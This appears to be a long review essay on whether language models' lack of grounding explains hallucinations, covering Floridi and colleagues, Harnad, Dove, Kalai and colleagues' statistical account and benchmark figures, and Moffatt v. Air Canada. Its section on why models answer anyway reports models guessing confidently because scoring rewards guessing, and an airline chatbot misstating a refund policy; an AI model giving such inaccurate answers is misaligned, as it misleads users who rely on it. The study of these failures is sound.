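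The model receives the same tokens from both. If it answers "Drive on the left and wear a seat belt", the answer is sound for Priya and dangerous for Marc. The only propositions that are safe whoever sent the prompt are those in both sets:

P_human(Priya) ∩ P_human(Marc) = {wear a seat belt}

Floridi and colleagues prove the general result that if the sources support an answer for everyone who might have sent the prompt, the answer is sound for each of them. They identify the largest relation that meets this requirement with a construction called the right Kan extension. The requirement is stricter than soundness, since "drive on the left" is sound for Priya even though the sources don't support it for everyone who might have sent her prompt. The requirement and soundness would be equivalent if every prompt could come from only one situation.

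A real chatbot has better options than mentioning only the seat belt. It could reply that people drive on the left in Britain and on the right in France, an answer that reliable sources would support for both users. It could also ask where the user is, but the framework covers only one prompt and one answer, so it cannot represent what the model would gain by asking. A driving instructor who received the same question by text message would have the same difficulty. The model fails here because it lacks information about the user, whether or not its words are grounded.

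### Why they call it circumvention

The philosophical argument starts with the people who write the training text. Floridi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which those people's words are grounded:

- **Perceptual grounding** comes from sensing and acting. Someone who writes "snow is white" has usually seen snow, and someone who writes "grasp" knows what it is like to tighten their fingers round a heavy object.
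- **Causal-informational grounding** comes from reliable channels between the world and what a person thinks. A writer who has never visited Paris may have learned about it from maps and documents by people who had.
- **Normative-social grounding** comes from taking part in a community whose members ask one another for reasons and hold one another responsible for what they say.

Floridi and colleagues represent experience in their diagram as an arrow, x: H → W, that runs directly from people's situations to the world. The model's route has no such arrow. They conclude that the model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France.

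They explain the difference through disquotation, a term from the theory of truth. In the logician Alfred Tarski's example, the sentence "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The first half mentions a sentence, and the second half is about snow. According to Floridi and colleagues, people make this move from words to things whenever they assert something and check it against the facts. They think that a model never makes this move, and instead finds patterns in quoted material and presents them in new combinations, which they call "re-quotation".

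This restates their conclusion more than it supports it. People who know Paris only from reading can still make claims about the city, because their word "Paris" refers to it. If a model's words or internal states also refer to Paris, the model can make claims about the city and not just about text, but whether they do refer to it is the point in dispute.

Floridi and colleagues call this circumvention because they think even a partial solution would require the system to develop at least a limited causal connection to the world for itself. A language model instead relies on training text written by grounded people. Words for causes and their effects tend to occur together, for instance, so text reflects some of the world's structure. H* marks out the questions on which people have written enough, and accurately enough, for this to work. Where it doesn't work, they say, the reason is that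 the model "has no grounding at all, only borrowed patterns", rather than that its grounding is weak.

### Whether hallucination follows from the missing link

Floridi and colleagues argue that a model without grounding cannot distinguish a plausible sentence from a true one. It might write that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin if the prompt triggers misleading associations. They conclude that people can manage hallucinations but never eliminate them.

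Their definition of hallucination does not support this conclusion. P_human(h) comes from consulting sources, so the human route, like the model's, lacks the experience arrow, and Alice does not have to look at a plant. Floridi and colleagues write that the arrow "does not intervene" in their analysis of hallucinations. Erasing it from the diagram would not change how any answer is classified. They also do not include lack of experience among the six points at which the two routes can diverge: tokenisation, the choice of training data, faulty generalisation, ambiguous prompts, random sampling and misreading of the output.

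A program that looks up Alice's question in a reliable encyclopedia and copies out the relevant sentence gives a sound answer without having experienced anything. If every weather report says it is dry in Leeds but Priya looks out of the window and sees rain, her experience leads her to a true answer that is unsound by the same criterion. Her statement that it is raining would count as a hallucination because the sources don't support it.

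OracleAgent, one of the systems that Floridi and colleagues cite, illustrates the same point. It is a research assistant for oracle bone script, an early form of Chinese writing, and it ties its answers to a knowledge base. Floridi and colleagues say this comes close to guaranteeing soundness, and they take it as evidence that a model has to rely on human content. But it also suggests that a system with no experience of its own can avoid hallucinating, in their sense, by relying on that content carefully.

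One of their formal results does involve experience, but it is the user's. They prove that the model's output amounts to knowledge if both routes lead to the same single possible world and the user's experience has already narrowed the possibilities to the actual one, in which case the user did not need to ask the model.

Part of the trouble is that "hallucination" changes meaning during the paper. In the formal analysis it means an output without support, which may happen to be true, but in the discussion of grounding it means an output that is untrue or meaningless.

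Floridi and colleagues have a better argument that does not depend on the definition. Unlike the encyclopedia program, a language model combines what it has learned into sentences nobody has written. Some will be false, and a model that cannot observe the world has one fewer way to catch them. This is convincing for questions that only observation can settle, such as whether it is raining in Leeds right now. But for most of what people ask chatbots, a careful person would check a source, which a model with a search tool can also do. The missing link to the world explains why a model cannot correct its sources by looking, but not why it would depart from them.

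### Photographs and tool results as human content

Floridi and colleagues argue that connecting a model to a camera does not supply the missing link to the world, because images only add to C, their set of human-authored content. A picture of a coffee cup, they say, is itself something that people made with a device. They say much the same of data from a robot's sensors. In their view, the results of searches, database queries and running code also enter the model's route as content, and so do not connect it to the world either.

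This is reasonable for a photograph in a textbook, which somebody composed and captioned, but less so for one taken by an automatic camera in a forest when a badger walks past. Nobody chose the moment, and perhaps nobody has seen the picture. The camera also seems to be the kind of reliable channel from the world to a representation that Floridi and colleagues count as causal-informational grounding.

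A further reason Floridi and colleagues give is that such systems process representations and lack the "experiential access" that people have. But the cells in a person's visual cortex respond to signals from the eye, not to the badger itself. If processing signals rules out contact with the world, people have no contact either. Otherwise, Floridi and colleagues need to say what experience adds. They describe human perception as continuous, dynamic and richly embodied, but a robot's perception could have those qualities to some degree.

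They might mean that the experience has to be conscious, which is more than Harnad, who posed the problem, requires. In an exchange with the chatbot Claude, he calls "experience" a "weasel-word" and says that grounding requires a system to interact with things in the right ways, whether or not it feels anything.

In the diagram, no machine can have an experience arrow, purely because the notation starts that arrow from H, which contains only human situations. But the arrow just takes a person's state to the set of worlds compatible with that state. Someone who isn't sure whether the snow outside is white or grey has two kinds of world left, and looking leaves one. A robot's camera could narrow down the possibilities in the same way. So Floridi and colleagues have argued that text found by a search tool is human content, but they have mostly stipulated that the output of automatic sensors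 and programs is too.

Their best defence is to limit the claim. They say their analysis concerns trained models without experiential access, and allow that it is contentious whether a much richer connection between a machine and its surroundings could amount to grounding. They also cite evidence that current connections are poor. Jones, Bergen and Trott found in 2024 that models trained on images and text responded to some features of pictures as people do, but differed from people on what one can do with an object. That supports a claim about how well models performed at the time, but the philosophical argument cannot rest on such results, because a later model that matched people would still be processing pixels.

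### A theorem that no source contained

Mathematics is a harder case for the definition of soundness, because a model can now reach a correct answer that no source contains. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. Unreleased versions of its language model, Claude, had found the main attack, as Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. A Chinese account, 每日天使's *人类最强加密防线被破解？* (2026), counts 132 main theorems in the papers. AI also wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

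A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in many dimensions. Some encryption systems designed to withstand quantum computers rely on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. Many of them use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the systems more efficient. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks had ignored this structure and treated such lattices as no easier to break than any others.

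The new algorithm exploits the structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, a quantum computer could solve some of these problems in about

n^(c log n)

steps, where n is the size of each structured part of the lattice, the number of parts is fixed and c is a constant. Computer scientists call this quasi-polynomial time. It grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ. If n is 1,024, then 2ⁿ has 309 digits, while n^(log₂ n) has only 31. The actual attack has enormous additional costs. Against the smallest versions of the current standards it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, so it falls well short of breaking them. What it overturned was the belief that security increases much faster as n grows.

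Suppose a researcher had asked the model in October 2026 whether a quantum computer could solve these problems in quasi-polynomial time. The two routes would have given:

- P_human(h) = {nobody knows a quasi-polynomial method, experts believe the problems are hard}
- P_AI(h) = {a quasi-polynomial method exists}

The model's proposition is not in the human set, so its answer would count as a hallucination. In December, once the papers were among the sources, the same answer would be sound, even though the algorithm and its proof would not have changed. A human mathematician who announced the theorem in October would also fail the test, but nobody would say she was hallucinating.

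Floridi and colleagues could reply that P_human(h) contains what a "suitably idealised" person could draw from the sources. An ideal mathematician could have derived the theorem from definitions already in print. This reply would require changing the criterion, which they call entailment but which only checks whether a proposition is in the set. If the sources state that John has two cats, for example, "John has at least one cat" follows from them but is a different proposition. Floridi and colleagues could add everything that follows from the sources to P_human(h). But then every theorem that follows from accepted axioms would be sound before anyone had proved it, and so would a lucky guess with no proof. Anyone using the criterion to check a mathematical answer would first have to work out whether the answer follows from the axioms.

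Their definition of a proposition has an odder result. If a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and mathematical truths hold in all of them, then every theorem is the same proposition. The new theorem would belong to P_human(h) as soon as any source relevant to the question stated any mathematical truth, and "2 + 2 = 4" would be an equally good reply to the researcher.

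A more promising answer starts from Floridi and colleagues' informal explanation that a hallucination is an output the available evidence does not warrant. A checked proof is excellent evidence. Since they count the results of tools as content, they could add that Lean's result becomes one of the sources as soon as the checker has run. The theorem would then be sound in October. This conclusion is right, but it requires a criterion that takes into account the evidence that comes with an answer, which comparing two sets of propositions does not do.

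They could also point out that people still have to interpret the result. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run some tests of their own when AI has written the Lean code. This fits the claim that the user supplies the last step on the model's route. But readers also have to interpret a formal proof that a mathematician wrote, so this does not distinguish models from people.

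The lattice results therefore count against soundness as a general definition of hallucination. Soundness works much better as a measure of how faithfully a chatbot reports a fixed body of documents, such as an airline's refund rules. The results weaken the claim of circumvention much less. Floridi and colleagues hold that models add nothing to the grounding of human language, and a theorem can add to what people know without adding to that grounding. People had already given "lattice" its meaning, and a computer can check a proof by the form of its symbols alone.

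### Cheating instead of circumventing

Harnad replied to the paper on 18 December 2025. He accepts that language models learn from text about the world rather than from the world itself, and that they depend on people who have grounding. But he objects to the word "circumventing", and in his view models are "cheating on the Turing Test" with a superhuman database of crib notes. He suspects that Turing, who did not foresee that a machine might have access to nearly everything people have written, would have dismissed the models' success for this reason.

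Whether something is cheating depends on what the test is for. A medical student who smuggles notes into an exam is cheating because the exam tests what she knows, but a doctor who looks up a dose in a handbook is not, because the patient only needs the right dose. Harnad treats the Turing Test as part of a scientific project to explain how people can do what they do, and a system that succeeds by drawing on the writing of millions of people is a poor explanation of how one person learns to talk. Floridi and colleagues are concerned with when people can rely on a model's answers, and for that purpose "circumventing" is the fairer word.

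Crib notes are also an imperfect comparison, because they contain the answers and nobody had written down the lattice theorems. Harnad says that models recombine what they have taken in. In *Language writ large* (2025), he suggests that some of the coherence of their output may come from constraints inherent in human language at a very large scale. If so, a model is using regularities that the people who wrote the text may not have noticed, which is rather different from copying from notes. Harnad can accept the new theorems without giving up his main claim, because a formal proof is a clear example of what he called a symbol system in 1990, and he never held that such a system needs grounding to follow its rules correctly.

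Harnad also criticizes the experience arrow as a "pale abstraction" of what grounding requires. An arrow from a person to a set of possible worlds represents what she can tell about the world, but not what she can do there. The arrow would be the same for someone who could only look at apples and never pick or peel one, and he doesn't think looking is enough for grounding.

Floridi and colleagues call language models epistemically parasitic. Harnad agrees, but he denies that people who learn from books are parasitic too, because they have grounded some words for themselves. He thinks a model cannot learn meanings from descriptions at all, because it has grounded none.

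It can still teach them, because he requires only the learner to have grounded the words used in a description. If a chatbot tells a birdwatcher that a female blackbird is brown with a faintly speckled breast, she can recognise one in her garden, provided that the description is correct and she understands the words.

The framework of Floridi and colleagues does not include that last condition. Their interpretation step maps the model's output to a set of propositions without considering the reader's situation, so a child who has not yet learned the word "speckled" would get the same propositions from the chatbot as the birdwatcher does. Floridi and colleagues could fix this by letting the step depend on h as well as on the output. The experience arrow would then affect the result, because a reader's experience would help determine what she can learn from an answer.

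### How much human thought runs on language

Harnad, like Floridi and colleagues, contrasts a model that has only language with people, who can also build on perception and action. The philosopher Guy Dove complicates this contrast in *Symbol Ungrounding* (2024), arguing that human semantic memory, our store of what words and concepts mean, is only partly grounded in the senses and movement. It also depends on learning specific to language.

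The title reverses Harnad's problem. Theories of embodied cognition try to ground concepts in perception and action, often by proposing that we understand a word by partly re-creating the experiences that go with it. This works well for "snow". But according to the introduction to *Minds in movement*, the journal issue in which Dove's article appeared, it leaves these theories with the opposite difficulty of explaining concepts like "justice", which seem to have no look or feel. One response is that abstract concepts are more concrete than they appear, once we include emotions and whole situations. For example, a child's idea of justice may well owe something to the anger of getting the smaller slice of cake.

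But people can't learn from that anger what an appeal court does, or why a judge should not hear a friend's case. They learn such things mostly by listening and reading. Dove takes the success of language models as evidence of how much information language provides for learning them. He argues that in a creature that also has a body, language gives access to a valuable kind of "ungrounded cognition", which allows people to think about things they could never perceive.

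If Dove is right, people do something like circumvention all the time. Someone who has learned about appeal courts only from other people's words relies on the contact that those people, or others before them, had with courts. So for much of our vocabulary, the way a model learns is closer to the way we learn than the example of snow suggests.

Floridi and colleagues answer that this kind of thinking presupposes an embodied foundation, and they report that Dove acknowledges this. A person who reads about appeal courts, for example, has already met people, heard arguments and been told off. Floridi and colleagues think the model has what language adds to human thought without the embodied foundation it grew from. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* (2026) likewise holds that language models do not discredit the idea that human language depends on the body to varying degrees.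 It describes their lack of a body as partly an advantage, because a system can train on text much faster than it could learn by acting.

The answer is correct about people, but it does not show that the foundation is necessary, because every person who has thought about justice also had a body. Language models separate, at least roughly, what language contributes from what the body contributes. Their competence with abstract subjects suggests that language carries most of the information needed to talk about those subjects well. Dove's argument leaves open the separate question of whether a system that has never directly grounded a word can mean anything by "justice".

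## 2025 to 2026: whether lack of grounding explains false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false statements to the statistics of learning from a limited sample and to tests that reward guessing. Its explanation does not mention grounding in Harnad's sense. The paper, by four computer scientists, most of them at OpenAI, appeared three months before Floridi and colleagues argued that hallucinations are inevitable without grounding. In the opening example, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

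### Facts that appear only once

Their argument about pre-training compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half of the statements are true ones of the kind found in the training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random. A language model can sort them if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that

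error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It compares how often the model produces statements above the threshold with how often those statements occur in the text it imitates.

Ignoring "I don't know" answers for now, suppose a model was trained on no text about Ana's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the model classifies them all as errors, including the true one, and gets half of the quiz wrong. Here δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.73 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73 per cent.

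For a whole collection of birthdays, the important number is the share of training examples that give a birthday found nowhere else in the text, perhaps because it appeared in a single obituary. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, this share also estimates how often the next example will be about someone the text has not covered at all. A model that imitates the text will give dates for such people about as often as the text does, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version of this result. The later one allows for questions and for answers of "I don't know". With probability of at least 99 per cent,

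error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of one-off facts, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. If s is 20 per cent and N is 100 million, the two middle terms come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a calibrated model gets at least 18 per cent wrong. A companion result shows that some calibrated model would get no more than about 20 per cent wrong. With only 10,000 examples the correction for sample size is 90 points, and the bound says nothing.

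The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has one correct answer and is written in only one way, and that no pattern links one answer to another. It also assumes that users' questions resemble those in the training text. Real text contains mistakes, which would raise the error rate. Adding more examples of "I don't know" does not remove the problem, because a calibrated model produces that answer only about as often as it appears in the text.

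The proof does not depend on whether the learner has senses. A robot with cameras and hands could not work out Ana's birthday by looking at her, and if it learned birthdays by imitating the same records, the same bound would apply.

The bound also does not explain some errors. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that its training text repeats, yet early chatbots were notorious for inventing books and articles. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a revised version of the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest the reason is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

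A missing connection between symbols and the world cannot explain mistakes in counting letters, because letters are part of the symbols. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so most of the letters do not reach it individually. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D.

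### Why a model answers anyway

A calibrated model must make errors, but post-training can move a model away from calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no post-training.

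Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of false statements on how models are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right gains, on average, a tenth of a point by guessing and nothing by declining. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth might give some, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between models, so they end up choosing models that guess.

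The proposed remedy is for each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and declining scores 0, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t at 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 80 per cent likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 60 per cent likely to be right has an expected score of −0.6 and should decline.

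Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and then told the models that errors carried no penalty.

| Model and instructions | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

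In the first two rows, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. The comparison between the last two rows matters more for the dispute about grounding. A change of instructions raised GPT-5-mini's wrong answers from 21 to 77 per cent. Lack of grounding cannot explain that difference, because the model had the same weights in both rows and therefore the same grounding or lack of it.

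A further experiment bears on the argument that an ungrounded model cannot tell a plausible sentence from a true one. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system declined to answer if they didn't. Wrong answers fell from 28 to 9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 44 to 14 for GPT-5, 47 to 15 for Grok 4 and 30 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. Right answers also fell, by 3 to 13 points. So a model's own output contains some evidence about which of its statements are false, though far from enough to catch them all.

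The argument for new scoring is less complete than the argument against the old scoring. Even when the question stated a penalty of three or nine points for wrong answers, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, and would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues show that their scoring would favour a more cautious system, but they did not train a model under it.

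### Where the two explanations conflict

Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as a result of training and incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency", while Floridi and colleagues write that hallucinations "cannot be technically eradicated". The two claims cannot both be true of systems that are free to decline to answer. Since Floridi and colleagues count a refusal as sound, the program with the database and calculator would never hallucinate by their criterion either. They could fairly reply that the program is much less useful than a chatbot and still depends on human sources, but these drawbacks do not make eliminating hallucinations impossible.

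But the explanations mostly concern different things. If someone asks a chatbot how warm her kitchen is, its lack of a thermometer there explains why it doesn't have the answer, but not why it would reply "21 degrees". A friend on the telephone couldn't feel the kitchen either, but would say so. Explaining the invented number requires something like Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing.

Floridi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ye and colleagues to support their view that hallucinations are structural. They report that the root cause was a model learning the patterns in its limited data instead of the general laws behind them. But learning from limited data is also a problem for grounded learners, so this finding fits the statistical explanation at least as well.

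### Error rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how well models recall facts about subjects such as law, health and business without searching the web. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, got 79 per cent right and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12 per cent wrong. It declined to answer the remaining 9 per cent or got them only partly right.

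The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. For Fable 5.2 that is 12 out of 21, about 57 per cent. Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rate, 4 per cent, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8 per cent. A rate of 8 per cent means at most 8 wrong answers per 100 questions, so the small model gave fewer false answers than Fable 5.2. It declined more of the questions it would have got wrong, which is a more plausible explanation than that its words are better connected to the world.

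Models' knowledge has also improved. In spring 2026, the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis recorded was 57 per cent, by GPT-5.5. Later that year, it reported 67 per cent accuracy and a net score of 43 for Claude Fable 5.1, which implies that the model answered 24 per cent of the questions wrongly. Fable 5.2 halved that error rate on a harder set of questions, from which the testers had removed those that most models could answer.

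The error rates that laboratories report depend heavily on the questions they use. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the document Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gave wrong answers to 12.1 per cent of questions on a multilingual test of facts and was "unsure" on 55.2 per cent. It rejected false premises in questions 80 per cent of the time. Aigazine, citing OpenAI's figures, reports that 0.8 per cent of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, though 5.8 per cent of its responses contained at least one major error. Because a long response contains many claims, a small error rate per claim can still leave errors in a fair number of responses.

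*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5, using web search, scored 90.8 per cent on a test of finding information. Comparing that figure with a recall score would not show how much search contributes, because the models and questions differ. To measure that, one model would have to answer the same questions with and without search.

Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. Search mostly gives a model more human writing, so these gains suggest that the models lacked records rather than sensory contact with the world. Models still have an incentive to guess when search finds nothing, and search doesn't help them count letters.

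### Noticing a new error

Reynolds points out that even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that some of a model's internal states refer to things in the world, the model could still have no way to detect new mistakes it makes about them. Whether such mistakes are detected depends on the whole arrangement of model, documents, tools, sensors and reviewers used for a particular task. An output is answerable to its target if a mismatch between the two can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws. An arrangement has corrective control if it can detect and repair new mismatches.

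A laboratory might produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" using a calibrated assay, a chemical test that staff regularly check against known standards. A text-only model might produce the same sentence because figures like that are common in laboratory reports. In both cases the sentence means the same thing and is true under the same conditions. But if the sample had contained 5 mg, the assay would probably have given a different figure, while the model would still have written 3.2 mg.

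A model that can run and revise its own code has corrective control over the mistakes that running the code reveals. If a model writes a function and stops, the function may be correct, but the model gets no feedback if it is wrong.

Reynolds distinguishes this live correction from correction that a model inherits from its training text. Scientists and editors have corrected many mistakes in that text, and training can preserve the effects. This works only if the people making the corrections were trying to get the facts right. Propagandists also revise their work, but they may do so to persuade more people, and a model trained on it inherits those revisions too.

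The correction a model inherits from training also stops when training ends. While developers train a model on sums that a program checks, the program can catch new errors, and the model is adjusted in response. After training, the model may be excellent at arithmetic but still have no way to tell whether today's sales figure is right. A user who points out a mistake supplies live correction, but it lasts only for that conversation unless the system stores and reuses it.

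Corrective control has five requirements:

- **Target access:** changes in the thing described can reach the arrangement.
- **Detectability:** the arrangement can register a mismatch against some standard.
- **Independence:** the check does not simply repeat the original error.
- **Attribution:** the signal is specific enough to show what needs changing.
- **Uptake:** the arrangement can make the change in time, and the change is an improvement.

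Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly warns when the readings drift. If everyone ignores the warnings, the readings stay wrong even though the arrangement meets every requirement except uptake.

The same distinction applies to the octopus and to Izzy, the man who has only a text screen. Philosophers disagree about whether their words refer to anything, but neither can correct a mistake using a fact that never appears in the messages. A proof checker, by contrast, can find errors in mathematics without perceiving the world. Whether a system is grounded is therefore a separate question from whether it can catch its mistakes, and users who want reliable answers have more reason to care about the second.

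### What each remedy should fix

If different errors come from different missing routes to the facts, each remedy should help with some tasks much more than others. Reynolds's predictions are roughly these:

| Remedy | Should help most with | Should leave errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of documents | Recent events, obscure facts, quotations and references | Questions that need a new measurement |
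| Running code | Calculations and programs with good tests | Requirements the tests leave out |
| Images | Recognising what is in view | Precise measurement and the effects of actions |
| Self-consistency | Slips and contradictions in reasoning | Mistakes that every attempt repeats |
| Human feedback | Tone and helpfulness, and accuracy where raters check the facts | Claims that raters accept because they sound right |

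Retrieval should help with an airline's refund rules, for instance, which Air Canada's chatbot got wrong although they were in writing. But a remedy works only if the model uses it. Reynolds calls a route "decorative" when it is present but doesn't affect the answer. The models that described X-rays nobody had supplied show how easily an image can become a decorative route.

The SimpleQA experiment is an early test of the prediction about self-consistency. When Kalai and colleagues told the models to answer every question and had each model choose the better of its two attempts, the share of right answers rose by only one or two percentage points. As Reynolds would expect, comparing a model's answers with one another can reveal uncertainty but adds few facts.

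Reynolds proposes a stronger test from medicine, in which some questions are about what the guidelines recommend and others require a current measurement from a particular patient. Retrieval should mainly improve answers to the first kind, and a measuring tool answers to the second. If retrieval alone improved both equally, that would count against the account.

Passing this test would not be enough, because a much simpler theory also predicts that models do better when they get the information a task requires. Reynolds accepts this and says researchers should also describe the routes in advance, then predict how new combinations of tools and tasks will turn out. If a simple measure of the information supplied predicts the results equally well, the more elaborate account can no longer be defended as useful for prediction.

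The theories could make different predictions about independent checking. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and two checkers each misjudge ten answers. One checker, closely related to the model, passes ten of the wrong answers. The other passes only two wrong answers but rejects eight right ones. Both are 90 per cent accurate and could have had the same information, but the second leaves far fewer errors. Reynolds predicts that checkers will be more useful for correction when their mistakes overlap less with the model's. So far Reynolds has tried the proposed analysis only on simulated data, which can show that the method works but not that real systems behave this way.

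### What the three views predict

The defect, circumvention and grounded views are mainly about meaning, and none of them predicts errors without further assumptions. The table lists the predictions that fit each view most naturally. Where there is already enough evidence to test a prediction, it seldom supports one view over the others, because the statistics of learning and the availability of checks also explain many of the results.

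| View | Prediction | Can the evidence judge it yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Defect: where errors fall | On everyday physical matters, and in forms that people would rarely produce, even where text is plentiful | **Not yet.** The best-documented failures with familiar objects come from older models. |
| Defect: what reduces them | The system's own perception and action, with little help from search or new scoring | **Yes, for factual questions, and it fails.** Declining to answer cuts false statements without any change in grounding. For questions about handling objects, it is open. |
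| Circumvention: where errors fall | Where human writing is scarce, inconsistent or out of date | **Largely, and it holds.** Models rarely get capitals wrong but often invent obscure facts. Kalai and colleagues predict this too, without appeal to grounding. |
| Circumvention: what reduces them | Better sources and more checking, though nothing eliminates them | **In part.** Retrieval helps, but a system that may decline can avoid hallucinating altogether. |
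| Grounded: where errors fall | Where training did not reward accuracy, or where the judges shared a mistake | **Not yet.** Researchers would need to examine models' internal states on questions the judges got wrong. |
| Grounded: what reduces them | Training that rewards answers for matching the facts | **Not as a test between the views.** Checked code and proofs can reduce errors whether or not a model's states refer to anything. |

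## 2021 to 2026: who is harmed and who is responsible under each view

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that language models would harm people partly because fluent text sounds as if somebody means it. When we read any text in our own language, we habitually imagine the writer, including what they know, what they want and what they think we know. According to the paper, a language model only joins up sequences of words that it has seen, "without any reference to meaning", so the writer we imagine when we read its output does not exist.

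### Text that nobody stands behind

The paper connects several harms with this assumption, including the spread of prejudice. Text from the web over-represents some groups. GPT-2's developers, for example, collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67 per cent of Reddit's American users in 2016 were men. A model can learn from such text that "doctor" means a man unless someone adds "woman", or that "tantrum" is a suitable word for a woman's complaint about sexism. Readers then see these associations in the model's output, and later models may learn them if that output ends up in their training text.

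Propagandists can also use fluent text deliberately. McGuffie and Newhouse got GPT-3 to write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. Extremists could fill a message board with posts like these to make possible recruits feel surrounded by like-minded people.

In one of the paper's examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post that said "good morning" in Arabic. Software had translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew. The mistake was hard to notice because the translation was fluent, whereas garbled text might have made readers suspicious.

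Later studies documented some of these harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues, covers an analysis of 35,390 conversation excerpts shared by users of the companion chatbot Replika. The analysts found verbal abuse, misinformation and content about self-harm, but because users chose what to share, the analysis cannot show how common such replies are. The review also describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people solved reasoning problems and could consult an AI assistant. When the assistant gave wrong answers, people did worse than those who had no assistant, but consulting it still made them more confident.

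That is good evidence that people trust fluent answers too much, but weaker evidence that the harm comes from a lack of meaning. A prejudiced columnist can understand every word and still spread prejudice, and a well-informed assistant that lied would have misled Shaw and Nave's participants too. Bender, Gebru and colleagues themselves note that the risk of someone extracting private details from a model's training text does not depend on how coherent the output seems.

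The more lasting point in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) is that synthetic text can enter a conversation without any person or organisation being answerable for its truth. This problem would remain even if a model's words referred to things in the world, but a court can address it by deciding who is answerable.

### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

The best-known decision of this kind is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within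 90 days of the date on their ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had linked to the correct page.

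Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. To win, they had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that it made an untrue or misleading statement, that it did so negligently, that they reasonably relied on the statement, and that they lost money as a result. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found that Moffatt had shown all five.

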